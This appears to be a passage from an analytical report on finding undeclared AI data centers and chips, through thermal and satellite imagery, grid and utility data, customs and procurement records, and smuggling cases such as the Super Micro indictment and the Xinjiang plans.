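xAI began removing turbines in May. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, said that about half of the remaining ones would keep running until a second substation was ready in the autumn, as Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry* reports. In June, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue. By then, satellite images showed that the company had taken away some smaller turbines but installed three larger ones. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July, when imaging still showed 24 on the site.

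xAI parked 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. On 15 January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency restated its policy that such machines need permits. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that nearly two weeks later, reporters flew a thermal drone over the site and found 15 unpermitted turbines running. Mississippi's regulators replied that the turbines were exempt because they stood on trailers. The NAACP later sued. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* reports that the group asked for an emergency order a month after suing, by which time xAI had added more turbines.

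The Southaven case also offers a rare chance to check a thermal count against records. Documents obtained by Floodlight showed that xAI had used at least 18 of the 27 turbines since November, three more than the 15 seen running in the drone's thermal images. Both numbers can be right, because operators switch turbines on and off. A single thermal survey gives a minimum number of turbines used over a season, and repeated flights at different hours would bring the count closer to the total.

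### Spinning fans and other signs

Ordinary satellite images occasionally show that cooling equipment is running. Many satellite cameras record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan blade appears in a different place in each colour. This leaves coloured streaks like those Epoch AI saw at Horinger.

Streaks are good evidence that a fan was turning when the satellite passed. A lack of streaks is much weaker evidence that the site is idle, because operators may leave some fans off in cold weather or keep them as spares, and a slow fan may leave no visible trace. Detecting fan motion also requires a sharp image, whereas thermal imagery with 3.5-metre pixels could show warm coolers without showing individual blades. A row of coolers that is both warm at night and streaked by day is very likely to be in use.

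Cooling towers sometimes give off visible plumes in cold, damp weather, when their vapour condenses. Night-time lights are less helpful. *Is Green Enough?* found that the Daxing site became much brighter after the airport was built, but an airport has many outdoor lights, while a data center needs few. Builders working at night may also light a data-center site more brightly than its operators later do.

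### What heat cannot settle

Thermal images are a poor way to find an unknown data center, because many other industrial sites are also hot. Friedland describes a public system, VIIRS Nightfire, that monitors more than 20,000 sources of infrared radiation every night, including gas flares. Most are far hotter than a chiller, so the system's catalogue is more useful for ruling out other industries than for finding data centers. With sharper images, an analyst can sometimes match the heat to particular equipment. In SatVu's *Hot or Not*, the analysis company AllSource knew what the equipment at a Texas gas plant was for, so it was able to match the heat to exhaust stacks and heat exchangers and conclude that the first production unit was running.

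Cloud blocks thermal infrared as it blocks visible light, so a thermal satellite cannot image a site through thick cloud, although SatVu advertises monitoring that works "regardless of weather". Landsat passes a site only about four times a month, so if cloud covered the site on 80% of passes, at least 40% of months would have no clear image.

Even a clear image gives little information about how hard a site is working. The heat that a fan removes depends on both the warmth of the air and the amount of it:

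heat removed = airflow × heat capacity of air × temperature rise

Removing 10 MW of heat with air that warms by 10 °C takes about 830 cubic metres of air per second. If the load fell to 5 MW and the operator halved the airflow, the air would still leave 10 °C warmer, and the metal around the fans might look almost the same to a satellite. Changes over time could reveal a shutdown or a new building coming into use, but calculating megawatts from a surface temperature would require the fan speed.

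Heat from a new site may also come from a test of its cooling system. Before chips arrive, engineers often run electric heaters in the halls, which warm the coolers and set the fans spinning just as computers would. An analyst who sees heat for a few days should therefore wait for later images before recording an opening date.

Heat provides no evidence of what the computers are doing. The Rockdale site mines bitcoin, but an AI data center with the same coolers and load could produce the same thermal image. Telling one AI task from another is harder still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that classifying what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power consumption is likely to be difficult, at least when a government is trying to deceive the inspectors. A satellite that records the temperature of a fan casing every few days provides far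 less information than a power meter.

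## Reading substations, power plants and grid demand

Outsiders can rarely read a data center's power meter, but they can often see the equipment that supplies its power. Some grid operators also publish enough data for an analyst to notice a very large new customer. Utilities, which bill customers directly, can notice much smaller ones.

### From lines and transformers to megawatts

The type of grid connection gives a crude first estimate of a data center's power demand. In the United States, a feeder, the local line that supplies homes and shops, typically peaks at about 6.5 MW (Parshall 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). A 100 MW data center would need about 15 of them, so its owner will almost always connect it to the high-voltage transmission network instead. New pylons that end at a large new building therefore suggest a load of tens of megawatts or more.

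The voltage narrows the range. On an ordinary three-phase line,

power ≈ 1.73 × voltage × current

so a 161-kilovolt line carries 150 MW at about 540 amperes. An analyst can guess the voltage from the size of the pylons and insulators, but the current that a line can carry depends on its wires, which look much alike from above. Colossus 1 in Memphis is an example. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), needed $1.7 million of improvements to a 161-kilovolt line before it could supply the site with 150 MW, according to MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*. A satellite image might not have shown the difference.

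A substation is usually a better guide to a data center's power demand than a power line, because it often serves a single large customer. Counting its transformers can still overstate demand, because utilities commonly install a spare. A yard with three identical transformers may be meant to carry the load of two.

The Federation of American Scientists estimated the capacity of one of the three substations at Colossus 1 from its area. The utility MLGW had published capacities for the other two in July 2024, on an annotated Google Earth image. The third covers about the same area as the larger of those two, so the federation inferred that it could supply about as much power. MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) gives later figures.

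| Substation | Earlier figure | MLGW in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast, older than the data center | 8 MW (published) | Supplying 8 MW |
| Northwest | 150 MW (published) | Supplying 142 MW |
| Southeast | About 150 MW (inferred from its area) | Under construction, to supply another 150 MW |

The close match is weak evidence that area predicts capacity. The federation used an image taken in October 2025, months after MLGW had announced the second 150 MW, so this was not a blind prediction. The oldest substation is also a counterexample. MLGW's earlier fact sheet described a plan to increase that substation's capacity sixfold, to 50 MW, by adding several circuit breakers, presumably without enlarging the yard much.

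A contract limit probably explains the gap between 142 and 150 MW better than the federation's suggestion that exact estimates may not be feasible. A substation may be able to deliver more than its customer is allowed to draw. The two working substations together supplied 150 MW, the amount that the Tennessee Valley Authority, which provides MLGW's electricity, had approved.

The grid connection also does not set an upper limit on the size of the data center. The three substations were to supply 300 MW in total, while Epoch AI puts the IT power of Colossus 1 at 340 MW, excluding cooling. The site also had gas turbines, 12 of which were visible in the October picture, so an analyst who counted only substations would have underestimated the site's power.

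### What grid operators publish

The public grid monitor run by the EIA, the American energy statistics agency, shows each hour's electricity demand about an hour later, and figures for parts of the largest grids follow after one or two days (EIA, 2020). Similarly, *Information on total load*, an article of a 2013 EU regulation that Britain kept after Brexit, requires grid operators to publish the total load in each bidding zone (an area with a single wholesale electricity price) within an hour.

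These grid demand totals don't come from customers' meters. APG's *Actual total load* explains that the Austrian operator adds power plant output and imports, then subtracts exports and the electricity that pumped-storage plants use. The result covers nearly all of Austria. The American hourly figures don't separate homes from factories. An analyst therefore has to detect a data center from a change in a whole region's demand.

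What helps is that data centers run day and night. The usual measure of steadiness is the load factor:

load factor = average demand ÷ peak demand

Most businesses close at night, and Parshall puts their typical load factor at about 0.5. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads (2026)* assumes 0.9 for data centers. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers (2026)* models a site averaging about 84 MW and gets a load factor of 0.95 if the workload is spread almost evenly, or 0.85 if the workload follows business hours.

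Those values come from assumptions and models, and real sites may be less steady. Training an AI model can make power use swing widely within a short time, although hourly data average out the fastest swings. xAI has also agreed to draw less power from the Memphis grid when demand there is high, so its grid load should fall at those times.

If a region's demand falls to 600 MW at night and rises to 1,000 MW in the evening, a new data center that draws a constant 200 MW raises the night-time minimum by a third but the evening peak by only a fifth. The most useful sign is therefore a rise in night-time demand that persists through every season.

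Other customers can cause the same rise. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among those with continuous loads. The weather also changes demand a lot. Steijn, Goli and Antonini (2025), in *DemandCast*, trained a model to predict the hourly pattern of demand from weather, population and income, and its average error on new data was 9.2%. In the example region, that is about 90 MW at the evening peak, so a step of 200 MW should stand out. On a grid ten times as large, the step would be well within the error for any single hour. An analyst could still find it by averaging over months, because weather errors partly cancel and a constant load does not. Averaging would not make it any easier to rule out a new factory, however.

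Much of the world publishes too little data for these methods. Steijn and colleagues assembled hourly data for only 56 countries. Their results include three countries in Africa (Algeria, Nigeria and South Africa) and none in the Persian Gulf or Central Asia, and China seems to contribute a single year. *Modelling reliability under deep decarbonisation of the European electricity grid (2025)* reports no hourly data for Turkey or North Africa on the shared European platform, and describes publication by Ukraine and Albania as unreliable. Data missing from one platform may still exist elsewhere, since Steijn and colleagues found figures for Turkey and Algeria.

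### 200 megawatts on a small grid

Annual totals are available for many more countries than hourly data, and on a small grid they may be enough. A data center that draws 200 MW all year uses

200 MW × 8,760 hours = 1,752,000 MWh, or about 1.75 terawatt-hours (TWh)

This is for an average draw of 200 MW. A 200 MW site running at 60 to 80% of capacity, which Epoch AI considers usual, would use 1.05 to 1.4 TWh a year.

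In the mid-2020s, Rwanda used a little over 1 TWh of electricity a year, Mongolia about 10 and Iceland nearly 20. The data center would more than double Rwanda's consumption and add about a sixth to Mongolia's and about 9% to Iceland's. Iceland's increase would be the easiest to misread, because aluminium smelters already use more than half of its electricity and expanding one of them could cause a 9% rise.

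Rwanda's average demand is only around 130 MW, so it could not hide such a load in its statistics or supply it from its existing grid. Somebody would have to build a power station or a power line from a neighbouring country, and an analyst might see either one long before the annual figures appeared. Without new supply, the load would probably cause blackouts.

### How utilities have found hidden miners

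Utilities have much better data than outsiders, and some have used it against cryptocurrency miners who steal electricity or run their machines on cheap household tariffs. Parshall has collected cases from press and official reports. Because the numbers are second-hand and Parshall says that AI wrote the paper's appendices, they are more reliable for scale than for exact counts.

| Place | Reported finds | Clue |
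|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 14,489 premises from 2020 to 2025 | Spikes in demand, and checks for tampered meters |
| Irkutsk, Russia | More than 1,000 cases in 2021, and over 8,000 suspected sites by August 2025 | Rising use and a changed daily pattern, according to an official's general account |
| Dagestan, Russia | About 900 machines drawing 3.2 MW | A fall in load when engineers cut the internet |
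| Chelan County, Washington | 28 unauthorised operations by March 2018 | Sustained spikes in use, among other methods |

In Dagestan, engineers ran an experiment in which they cut the internet in two villages without warning and measured how far the electrical load fell. Cryptocurrency mining machines stop working without a connection, while refrigerators and lights keep drawing power. The test might not work on an AI data center, because a training run inside one building doesn't need a constant internet connection.

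These successes don't show what share of miners the utilities found. Iranian officials said that in three years they had seized 240,000 machines, which had used about 800 MW. They estimated that some 700,000 more were still running, using about 2,000 MW. If those figures are right, the authorities had found about a quarter of the machines.

The best-documented search of a whole grid was for cannabis farms. BC Hydro, the public utility of British Columbia, estimated in 2006 that growers were stealing 500 gigawatt-hours a year, and later raised the figure to 850. The company denied an opposition politician's accusation that it had inflated its estimates to justify new meters. The higher figure equals an average draw of 97 MW, as much as a large data center, but Parshall calculates that it was only 1.6% of the utility's sales. The growers probably used thousands of houses.

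BC Hydro installed smart meters and later added an energy balance, which compares the electricity that enters a feeder with the electricity that customers on it pay for:

unexplained energy = energy supplied − energy billed − normal losses

It used about 9,000 measuring points across the province. According to BC Hydro, theft was on course to fall to 175 gigawatt-hours a year or less. Parshall points out that theft was already declining when the balance arrived, so the smart meters and earlier analysis were responsible for most of the decline.

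An energy balance detects only electricity that nobody pays for, because a data center that pays its bill adds equally to the electricity supplied and the electricity billed. A 97 MW data center would also need its own substation, so the utility would know about it from the start. For a large site on the grid, the main difficulty is therefore whether the utility knows what the load is for and will tell anyone.

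### When the power comes from the site itself

Utility records can also omit nearly all of a huge site's power use. On 22 July 2025, MLGW (2025) stated that it was supplying about 0.5 MW to the address of Colossus 2 and was not powering the supercomputer. By October, the site had 239 MW of IT power, and xAI had brought in the Southaven turbines to power it.

EIA's hourly demand figures leave out behind-the-meter power, which is electricity that a site generates for itself, even when it comes from a large industrial plant. The agency also publishes the monthly output of individual large power plants, so in the United States the load may show up there, though later and in less detail. A country with poor statistics may have no such record.

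A power plant generating 200 MW at 38% efficiency needs about 526 MW of heat from its fuel. A gas plant would burn some 1.2 million cubic metres of natural gas a day, which in practice requires a pipeline or a liquefied gas terminal. A diesel plant would burn about 1.26 million litres a day, or 42 road tankers of 30,000 litres each. Gas pipes are mostly underground, but laying them leaves a long strip of bare earth, and utilities may record the connection. According to MLGW's update, xAI paid for an 8-inch connection to the gas main at Colossus 1.

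Burning fuel also produces nitrogen oxides. Satellites can measure one of them, nitrogen dioxide, from the sunlight it absorbs. The European instrument TROPOMI covers nearly the whole Earth every day, but its pixels are about 3.5 by 5.5 kilometres, so researchers combine months of images with wind data to trace the gas to its source. They can isolate sources that emit as little as roughly 0.1 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per second, or perhaps 0.03 where the air is clean and the sky is usually clear.

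Whether a 200 MW plant exceeds that limit depends on how it generates power. The emission rates below are rough assumptions for plants with basic pollution controls or none.

| Plant | Assumed emissions per MWh | Emissions at 200 MW | Likely to be detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines with basic controls | 0.4 kg | 0.02 kg/s | Probably not |
| Coal plant without controls | 3 kg | 0.17 kg/s | Yes, away from other sources |
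| Diesel engines without controls | 10 kg | 0.56 kg/s | Yes |

A remote site that runs on diesel could therefore appear in free satellite data, but a gas plant with modern filters would be far below the detection limit. A gigawatt of gas turbines would emit about 0.11 kilograms per second, which is just detectable, though traffic and other industry could hide it near a city. Hydropower produces no exhaust, so this method would have missed Bhutan's bitcoin mines.

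The VIIRS sensors on American weather satellites can detect very faint night-time light, but its brightness can't be used to estimate a data center's power demand, because lighting uses a negligible share of the site's electricity. The sensors image the Earth every night with pixels of about 750 metres, and the lower limit of NASA's processed data is about 0.5 nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian. Over a 500-metre square, that is only about 4 watts of light leaving the ground, which a few floodlights on pale sand could exceed on a clear, moonless night. A new light in an empty desert is easy to find, but it could be a mine, a border post or a workers' camp. In a suburb, street lamps would mask the same floodlights.

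### Energy monitoring as a check on AI agreements

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes energy monitoring among ten ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement on AI. A government could obtain another country's grid data through espionage or place its own measuring devices on the grid, then estimate a site's computing from the energy it receives. As a precedent, the paper cites economists who compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suspected the growth figures were exaggerated.

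Measurements of a site's power use would probably catch only large violations. Even a perfect reading would leave the amount of computing uncertain unless inspectors knew which chips the site used.

The main objection is that a heavy industrial user could mask a data center's load. Parshall estimates that only about fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough to do so. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s, which draw some 32 MW with cooling. If a factory had to use at least five times as much power to hide them, it would need an average load of about 150 MW. The sites that large are all in well-documented industries such as refining, steel and semiconductors, and inspectors could visit every one.

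Masking becomes even harder as the data center grows. By the same rule, hiding 200 MW would take a factory that averages 1,000 MW. An aluminium smelter uses about 14 MWh per tonne, so one drawing that much power would normally produce over 600,000 tonnes a year and be one of the larger smelters in the world. If 200 MW went to computers instead, it would produce about 125,000 tonnes less metal a year than its electricity use implied, and an inspector who could check both its output and its electricity use would notice the difference.

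The objection is much stronger for very small clusters. According to Parshall, about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips, so a treaty that had to account for every small cluster would depend on random inspections.

The five-to-one rule is an assumption. Parshall tested a simple alarm by adding a constant load to the records of 804 real meters and flagging any meter whose monthly consumption rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. The alarm missed 17 to 26% of cases when the added load was 20 to 100% of the building's own. With no added load, it still flagged 17 meters, about 2%. At that rate, the roughly 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kW would produce some 20,000 false alarms, and the fifty largest industrial sites would produce about one. The industrial estimate is less certain because only a handful of the test meters were industrial.

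A more serious difficulty is that the country under suspicion usually controls the data. Parshall's results apply to a country that monitors its own grid and trusts its meters. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, and a government that wanted a secret data center could tell its utility what to report. The smelter's production figures might come from the same government. Foreign inspectors would need their own meters, or at least the right to visit the largest electricity users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* treats power measurements as one layer of verification, alongside satellite images and inspections of suspect sites.

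Energy monitoring will also become less effective as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that pace, the same computing would need about 12 MW after five years. A treaty that used power as its threshold for inspection would have to lower the threshold every year, and each reduction would make more factories, hospitals and universities subject to inspection.

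## Following chips, equipment and contracts through trade and procurement records

More efficient chips reduce the electricity a data center needs, but its owner still has to buy the chips, ship them and put them in a building. These steps can leave records before there is anything to photograph. Most records describe an order, a shipment or a plan, so an analyst has to check separately whether the equipment reached the site.

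### Customs data

Customs agencies sort imports by tariff code, and nearly all countries use the same first six digits. AI servers usually come under 8471.50, along with ordinary servers and the main units of many office computers. Many GPU boards come under 8473.30, which covers parts for every kind of computer. An analyst can't count AI chips from categories this broad.

In a small economy, the value of computer imports can still reveal a large data center. At Epoch AI's rate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, 100 MW of computers costs about $2.6 billion. If a country normally imports $200 million of computers a year, that purchase would raise the total fourteenfold. In a country that imports $30 billion, it would add about 9%, an increase that strong laptop sales could also produce. Import figures helped reporters confirm that Bhutan, a small economy, was mining bitcoin.

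Weight is also useful where the customs agency publishes it. At the same rate, a rack of 72 B200 chips, which weighs about 1.4 tonnes, costs about $3.9 million, or roughly $2,800 per kilogram. A 2-kilogram, $1,000 laptop costs $500 per kilogram. A sudden rise in the value per kilogram of a country's computer imports would therefore suggest AI hardware, though loose processors for an assembly plant could have the same effect.

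Re-export is a bigger problem. Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan all handle many servers bound for other places, so an arrival there is weak evidence of where the chips will run. Analysts can compare two countries' records of the same trade:

gap = exports that A reports to B − imports that B reports from A

The gap between reported exports and reported imports is rarely zero, because importers usually include freight and insurance in the value while exporters don't, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. A large, persistent gap may mean that goods went somewhere else. But the comparison can't reveal servers that arrived as declared and then left again without a record.

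### Cooling and electrical equipment

Chips are light for their price. The computers for a 100 MW site would fill about 660 racks and weigh some 930 tonnes, which a large cargo aircraft could carry in about nine flights. The power and cooling equipment is much bulkier. A transformer for such a site can weigh more than 100 tonnes, so it usually travels by ship and then on a special road trailer. At a peak PUE of 1.4, full backup power would require about 47 diesel generators of 3 MW each. An air-cooled site might also need 70 to 90 chillers of 1.5 MW each.

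Some tariff codes for power and cooling equipment are narrower than those for computers. Code 8504.23 covers only liquid-filled transformers above 10,000 kilovolt-amperes, or roughly 10 MW. Code 8502.13 covers diesel generators above 375 kilovolt-amperes, so it also includes backup generators for large hotels. Chillers share their codes with many other types of refrigeration equipment.

Builders install transformers and chillers before the computers, so import records for this equipment can give an analyst months of warning. If transformers, generators and chillers all go to one district within a year, the analyst can apply a version of the three-feature test to the trade records, with the same risk of mistaking a semiconductor factory for a data center. This method works poorly in China, which makes all three kinds of equipment itself and may not import any.

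Manufacturers sometimes announce large orders to impress investors. An announcement may omit the customer but give the region and capacity, which are enough to start a search. However, the customer may later cancel the order or spread it over several sites.

### Tenders, filings and job advertisements

Public bodies in China publish procurement notices, which often name chips that the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell there. Trading in the chips is not illegal on the mainland, as the South China Morning Post noted in 2024, so buyers have little reason to hide their interest. That year C4ADS, an American research organisation, searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for restricted chips and the servers that contain them, and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers.

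A technical specification can identify a chip even when the label is misleading. Live in the Future describes a study in which the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, examined tenders from late 2025. Several Chinese universities had asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 has that much, and no Chinese chip then in production did.

A tender shows that a buyer wanted the chips, but a contract award is better evidence that it got them, and a delivery record is better still. Baptista, reporting for Reuters in March 2026, found Chinese universities that had bought restricted chips in servers made by the American company Super Micro, and two other institutions whose tenders had no clear outcome. A completed purchase may not involve recent smuggling, because the seller may have used stock from before the American rules tightened. In 2024, Reuters couldn't determine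 whether 11 little-known sellers had done this.

Most of these purchases are also far too small to point to a large data center. A Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, which appears in LexisNexis' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*, found several orders for a single eight-chip server. One of the larger plans was for 128 H200 servers in Hubei province, at 307 million yuan. That works out to a believable 2.4 million yuan, or about $340,000, per server. A budget a tenth that size would have suggested that the planners had named a chip they couldn't buy.

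Company filings can connect a site to its lender, landlord or main customer, and company registers can help show whether a buyer is plausible. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced a Florida case against four people. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the alleged buyer, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal. A large GPU order from a real estate company with no sales deserves a closer look. A new company with a vague name is weaker grounds for suspicion, because legitimate developers use such companies too.

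Job advertisements mainly help to date and locate a site. An operator has to hire electricians and cooling technicians before the site opens, and the advertisements often name a town. However, recruiters may advertise before a project has its funding, and an ordinary data center needs many of the same workers.

### The Xinjiang and Qinghai plans

In July 2025, Bloomberg published an investigation that began with investment approvals, tender documents and company filings from Xinjiang and Qinghai, two regions in western China. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, local governments had authorised 39 data centers, whose developers planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. About 70% of the computing capacity, or some 80,500 chips, was planned for a single compound in Yiwu County, in the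 Xinjiang desert.

According to the documents, Nyocor, an energy company from Tianjin, planned 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, beginning with 250 servers and 2,000 chips. Both fit the usual eight chips per server. For all 39 projects, the same ratio gives about 14,400 servers, which is consistent with Bloomberg's estimate of more than 14,000. This agreement shows that the planners had a real server in mind, but they would have written the same numbers with or without a supplier.

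Bloomberg confirmed a building site on the outskirts of Yiwu, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that by June 2025 at least seven of the 39 projects were being built or had won tenders for computing services. Reporters also asked eight operators in Yiwu for interviews, but the operators ignored the requests, refused, or agreed and then cancelled, according to extracts in skybrian-links' *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*.

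The documents did not explain how the companies would get the chips, and Bloomberg found no evidence that China had collected 115,000 banned chips or could do so. Two former senior officials in the Biden administration thought the whole country had about 25,000, less than a third of the number planned for Yiwu alone. The planners may have expected smuggled chips, hoped for a change in American policy, or named the best chip available to make an application look serious. Local officials were offering a 20% discount on electricity, which gave developers a reason to apply early and promise a lot.

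Analysts could use satellite images to check part of the plan. At about 130 MW per 100,000 H100s, the Yiwu chips would need roughly 105 MW. If analysts found cooling equipment for only 20 MW at the finished compound, they could conclude that the owner had not carried out the plan. Cooling for 105 MW would support the planned size, but it would not show whether the chips were Nvidia's or Huawei's.

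Later documents make an all-Nvidia site seem less certain. The Reuters review describes a June 2025 tender for a computing hub in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, that would combine more than 8,000 H200s with 12,000 gaming chips and 4,500 servers with Huawei processors. The tender gives a total of 20,000 petaflops, a measure of computing speed. That total is hard to interpret without knowing which arithmetic precision the planners meant, because the H200s alone would provide about 16,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision but only 8,000 at 16-bit.

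Despite these gaps, the documents revealed projects in Xinjiang that American investigators apparently didn't know about. According to Asia Business Daily, Bloomberg interviewed more than ten people, including US government investigators, and they were unaware of the projects. The approvals dated from the last quarter of 2024, six to nine months before the plans became widely known, and the chips could still have been on their way at that point.

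### The Super Micro servers

The people Bloomberg interviewed also knew of no illicit network that could deliver more than 100,000 chips to one place. Prosecutors have since described a large network, though possibly not one of that size. In March 2026, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. At $340,000 each, that is about 7,400 servers, half the number in the Xinjiang plans, though no public evidence connects the purchases to those plans.

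The alleged route shows why customs figures are hard to interpret. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and on to Southeast Asia, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers took this route in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

Inspections did not stop the scheme. When Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed them non-working replicas of the servers. EconoTimes reports that the auditors counted 2,107 servers. A camera recorded people preparing replicas in December, on the eve of an inspection by the US Commerce Department.

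Servers worth $2.5 billion would need nearly 100 MW of IT power at Epoch AI's rate, and a warehouse lacks the electricity supply and cooling for that. The orders were private, but an outside analyst who had known their size could have asked where the buyer's data center was, then looked for it in satellite images. The buyer could have answered that the building wasn't ready, but this would have become less believable every month.

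The Justice Department credits the FBI and the Commerce Department with the investigation but doesn't explain what prompted it. The charges came about ten months after the shipments of spring 2025 and more than a year after the first purchases. The broker pleaded guilty in November 2026, the co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the manager is still at large. On 8 December, prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao alongside the co-founder and the manager. They allege that he financed purchases for Singapore-based Megaspeed and its customers (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly used his own companies to hide who the servers were for.

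Sellers sometimes notice a suspicious order before they ship it. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and send them to China through Thailand. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the buyers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it. Nvidia has an interest in describing its checks as effective, but a check on the buyer is well timed to stop smuggling because it happens before the goods leave.

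Nvidia's view of chip diversion has changed. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. In December 2026, he told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also testified that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened several sales after Nvidia's own.

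### Chips abroad, users in China

A company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting or installing servers in another country. On 22 July 2026, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios said that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Chiacu reported for Reuters. The Information then reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips, including the advanced Blackwell generation to which the GB300 belongs. Those sources confirmed the kind of chip, but the claim that Moonshot used the servers in Thailand comes only from the White House.

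Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew about the servers. He spoke roughly a week after Moonshot released K3, when the training was already over. By then, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau was formally investigating whether Chinese firms like Moonshot had access to advanced American chips, according to Schwartz of The Information.

In February 2026, an American official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its next model, then expected within days, on Blackwell chips. The official declined to say how the government had learned this, the Deccan Herald reported.

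| Activity | When it took place | When it became public | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang and Qinghai plans | Approved in late 2024 | July 2025 | Public approvals, tenders and filings |
| Super Micro servers | 2024 to 2025 | March 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Attempted purchase through Thailand | Before March 2026 | March 2026 | Seller's checks, according to Nvidia |
| DeepSeek's use of Blackwell chips | Before February 2026 | February 2026 | Not disclosed |
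| Moonshot's use of GB300 chips in Thailand | Before late July 2026 | July 2026 | Not disclosed |

The delays in the table are probably shorter than usual, because the table leaves out schemes that nobody has discovered. Governments may have known about some of these cases long before announcing them.

A large data center abroad is no harder to see than a domestic one. One in Thailand has cooling equipment like any other, and its developer may publish more about it than a developer in Xinjiang would. Identifying who uses it is harder, because that information is usually in a private cloud contract.

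### Counting the chips that nobody has located

If analysts can estimate how many chips a country has, they can subtract the ones at known sites:

unlocated computing = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic production − retired chips − computing at known sites

ChinaTalk did the first part of this calculation for China soon after the Super Micro charges, and added the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It did not subtract chips that had failed.

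| Source of computing | Median estimate, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimated for the world's leading chip designers at the time. The lower and upper ends of its range are almost exactly the sums of the four estimates' lower and upper ends. All four estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. If their errors were independent, a 90% range would be closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million.

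Remote use and smuggling account for most of the uncertainty. American cloud companies wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how much of their computing serves Chinese customers, so the estimate for remote use depends on reports about individual projects and a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The smuggling estimate relies on a simulation that draws thousands of random values for the unknown quantities. News of the Super Micro case alone raised the simulation's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The 2024 smuggling figure comes from the think tank CNAS, which estimated 140,000 chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000.

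Converting chip counts to H100e may also understate how useful some chips are. China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100e because their arithmetic is slow. But they have plenty of fast memory, and ChinaTalk thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at running trained models.

A second ChinaTalk article started from the computing that Chinese models would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared notes only after finishing, so the agreement is encouraging, but with ranges this wide it could be luck. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, and half as much if it refers to 8-bit. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is 1.8 million,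 so the official figure fits well only if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100e and VNET's campus in Ulanqab has 123,000. Together, these two known sites hold about 11% of the 1.8 million, so some 1.6 million H100e are elsewhere.

A calculation for one type of chip is more reliable because it avoids mixing smuggled chips with Chinese ones. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger has about 105,000 of them, and Ulanqab would have about 160,000 if Epoch AI's guess about its chips is right. That leaves around 640,000, which would need roughly 1,000 MW of IT power at Horinger's rate of about 1.6 kW per chip. This is equivalent to about six more sites of Horinger's size.

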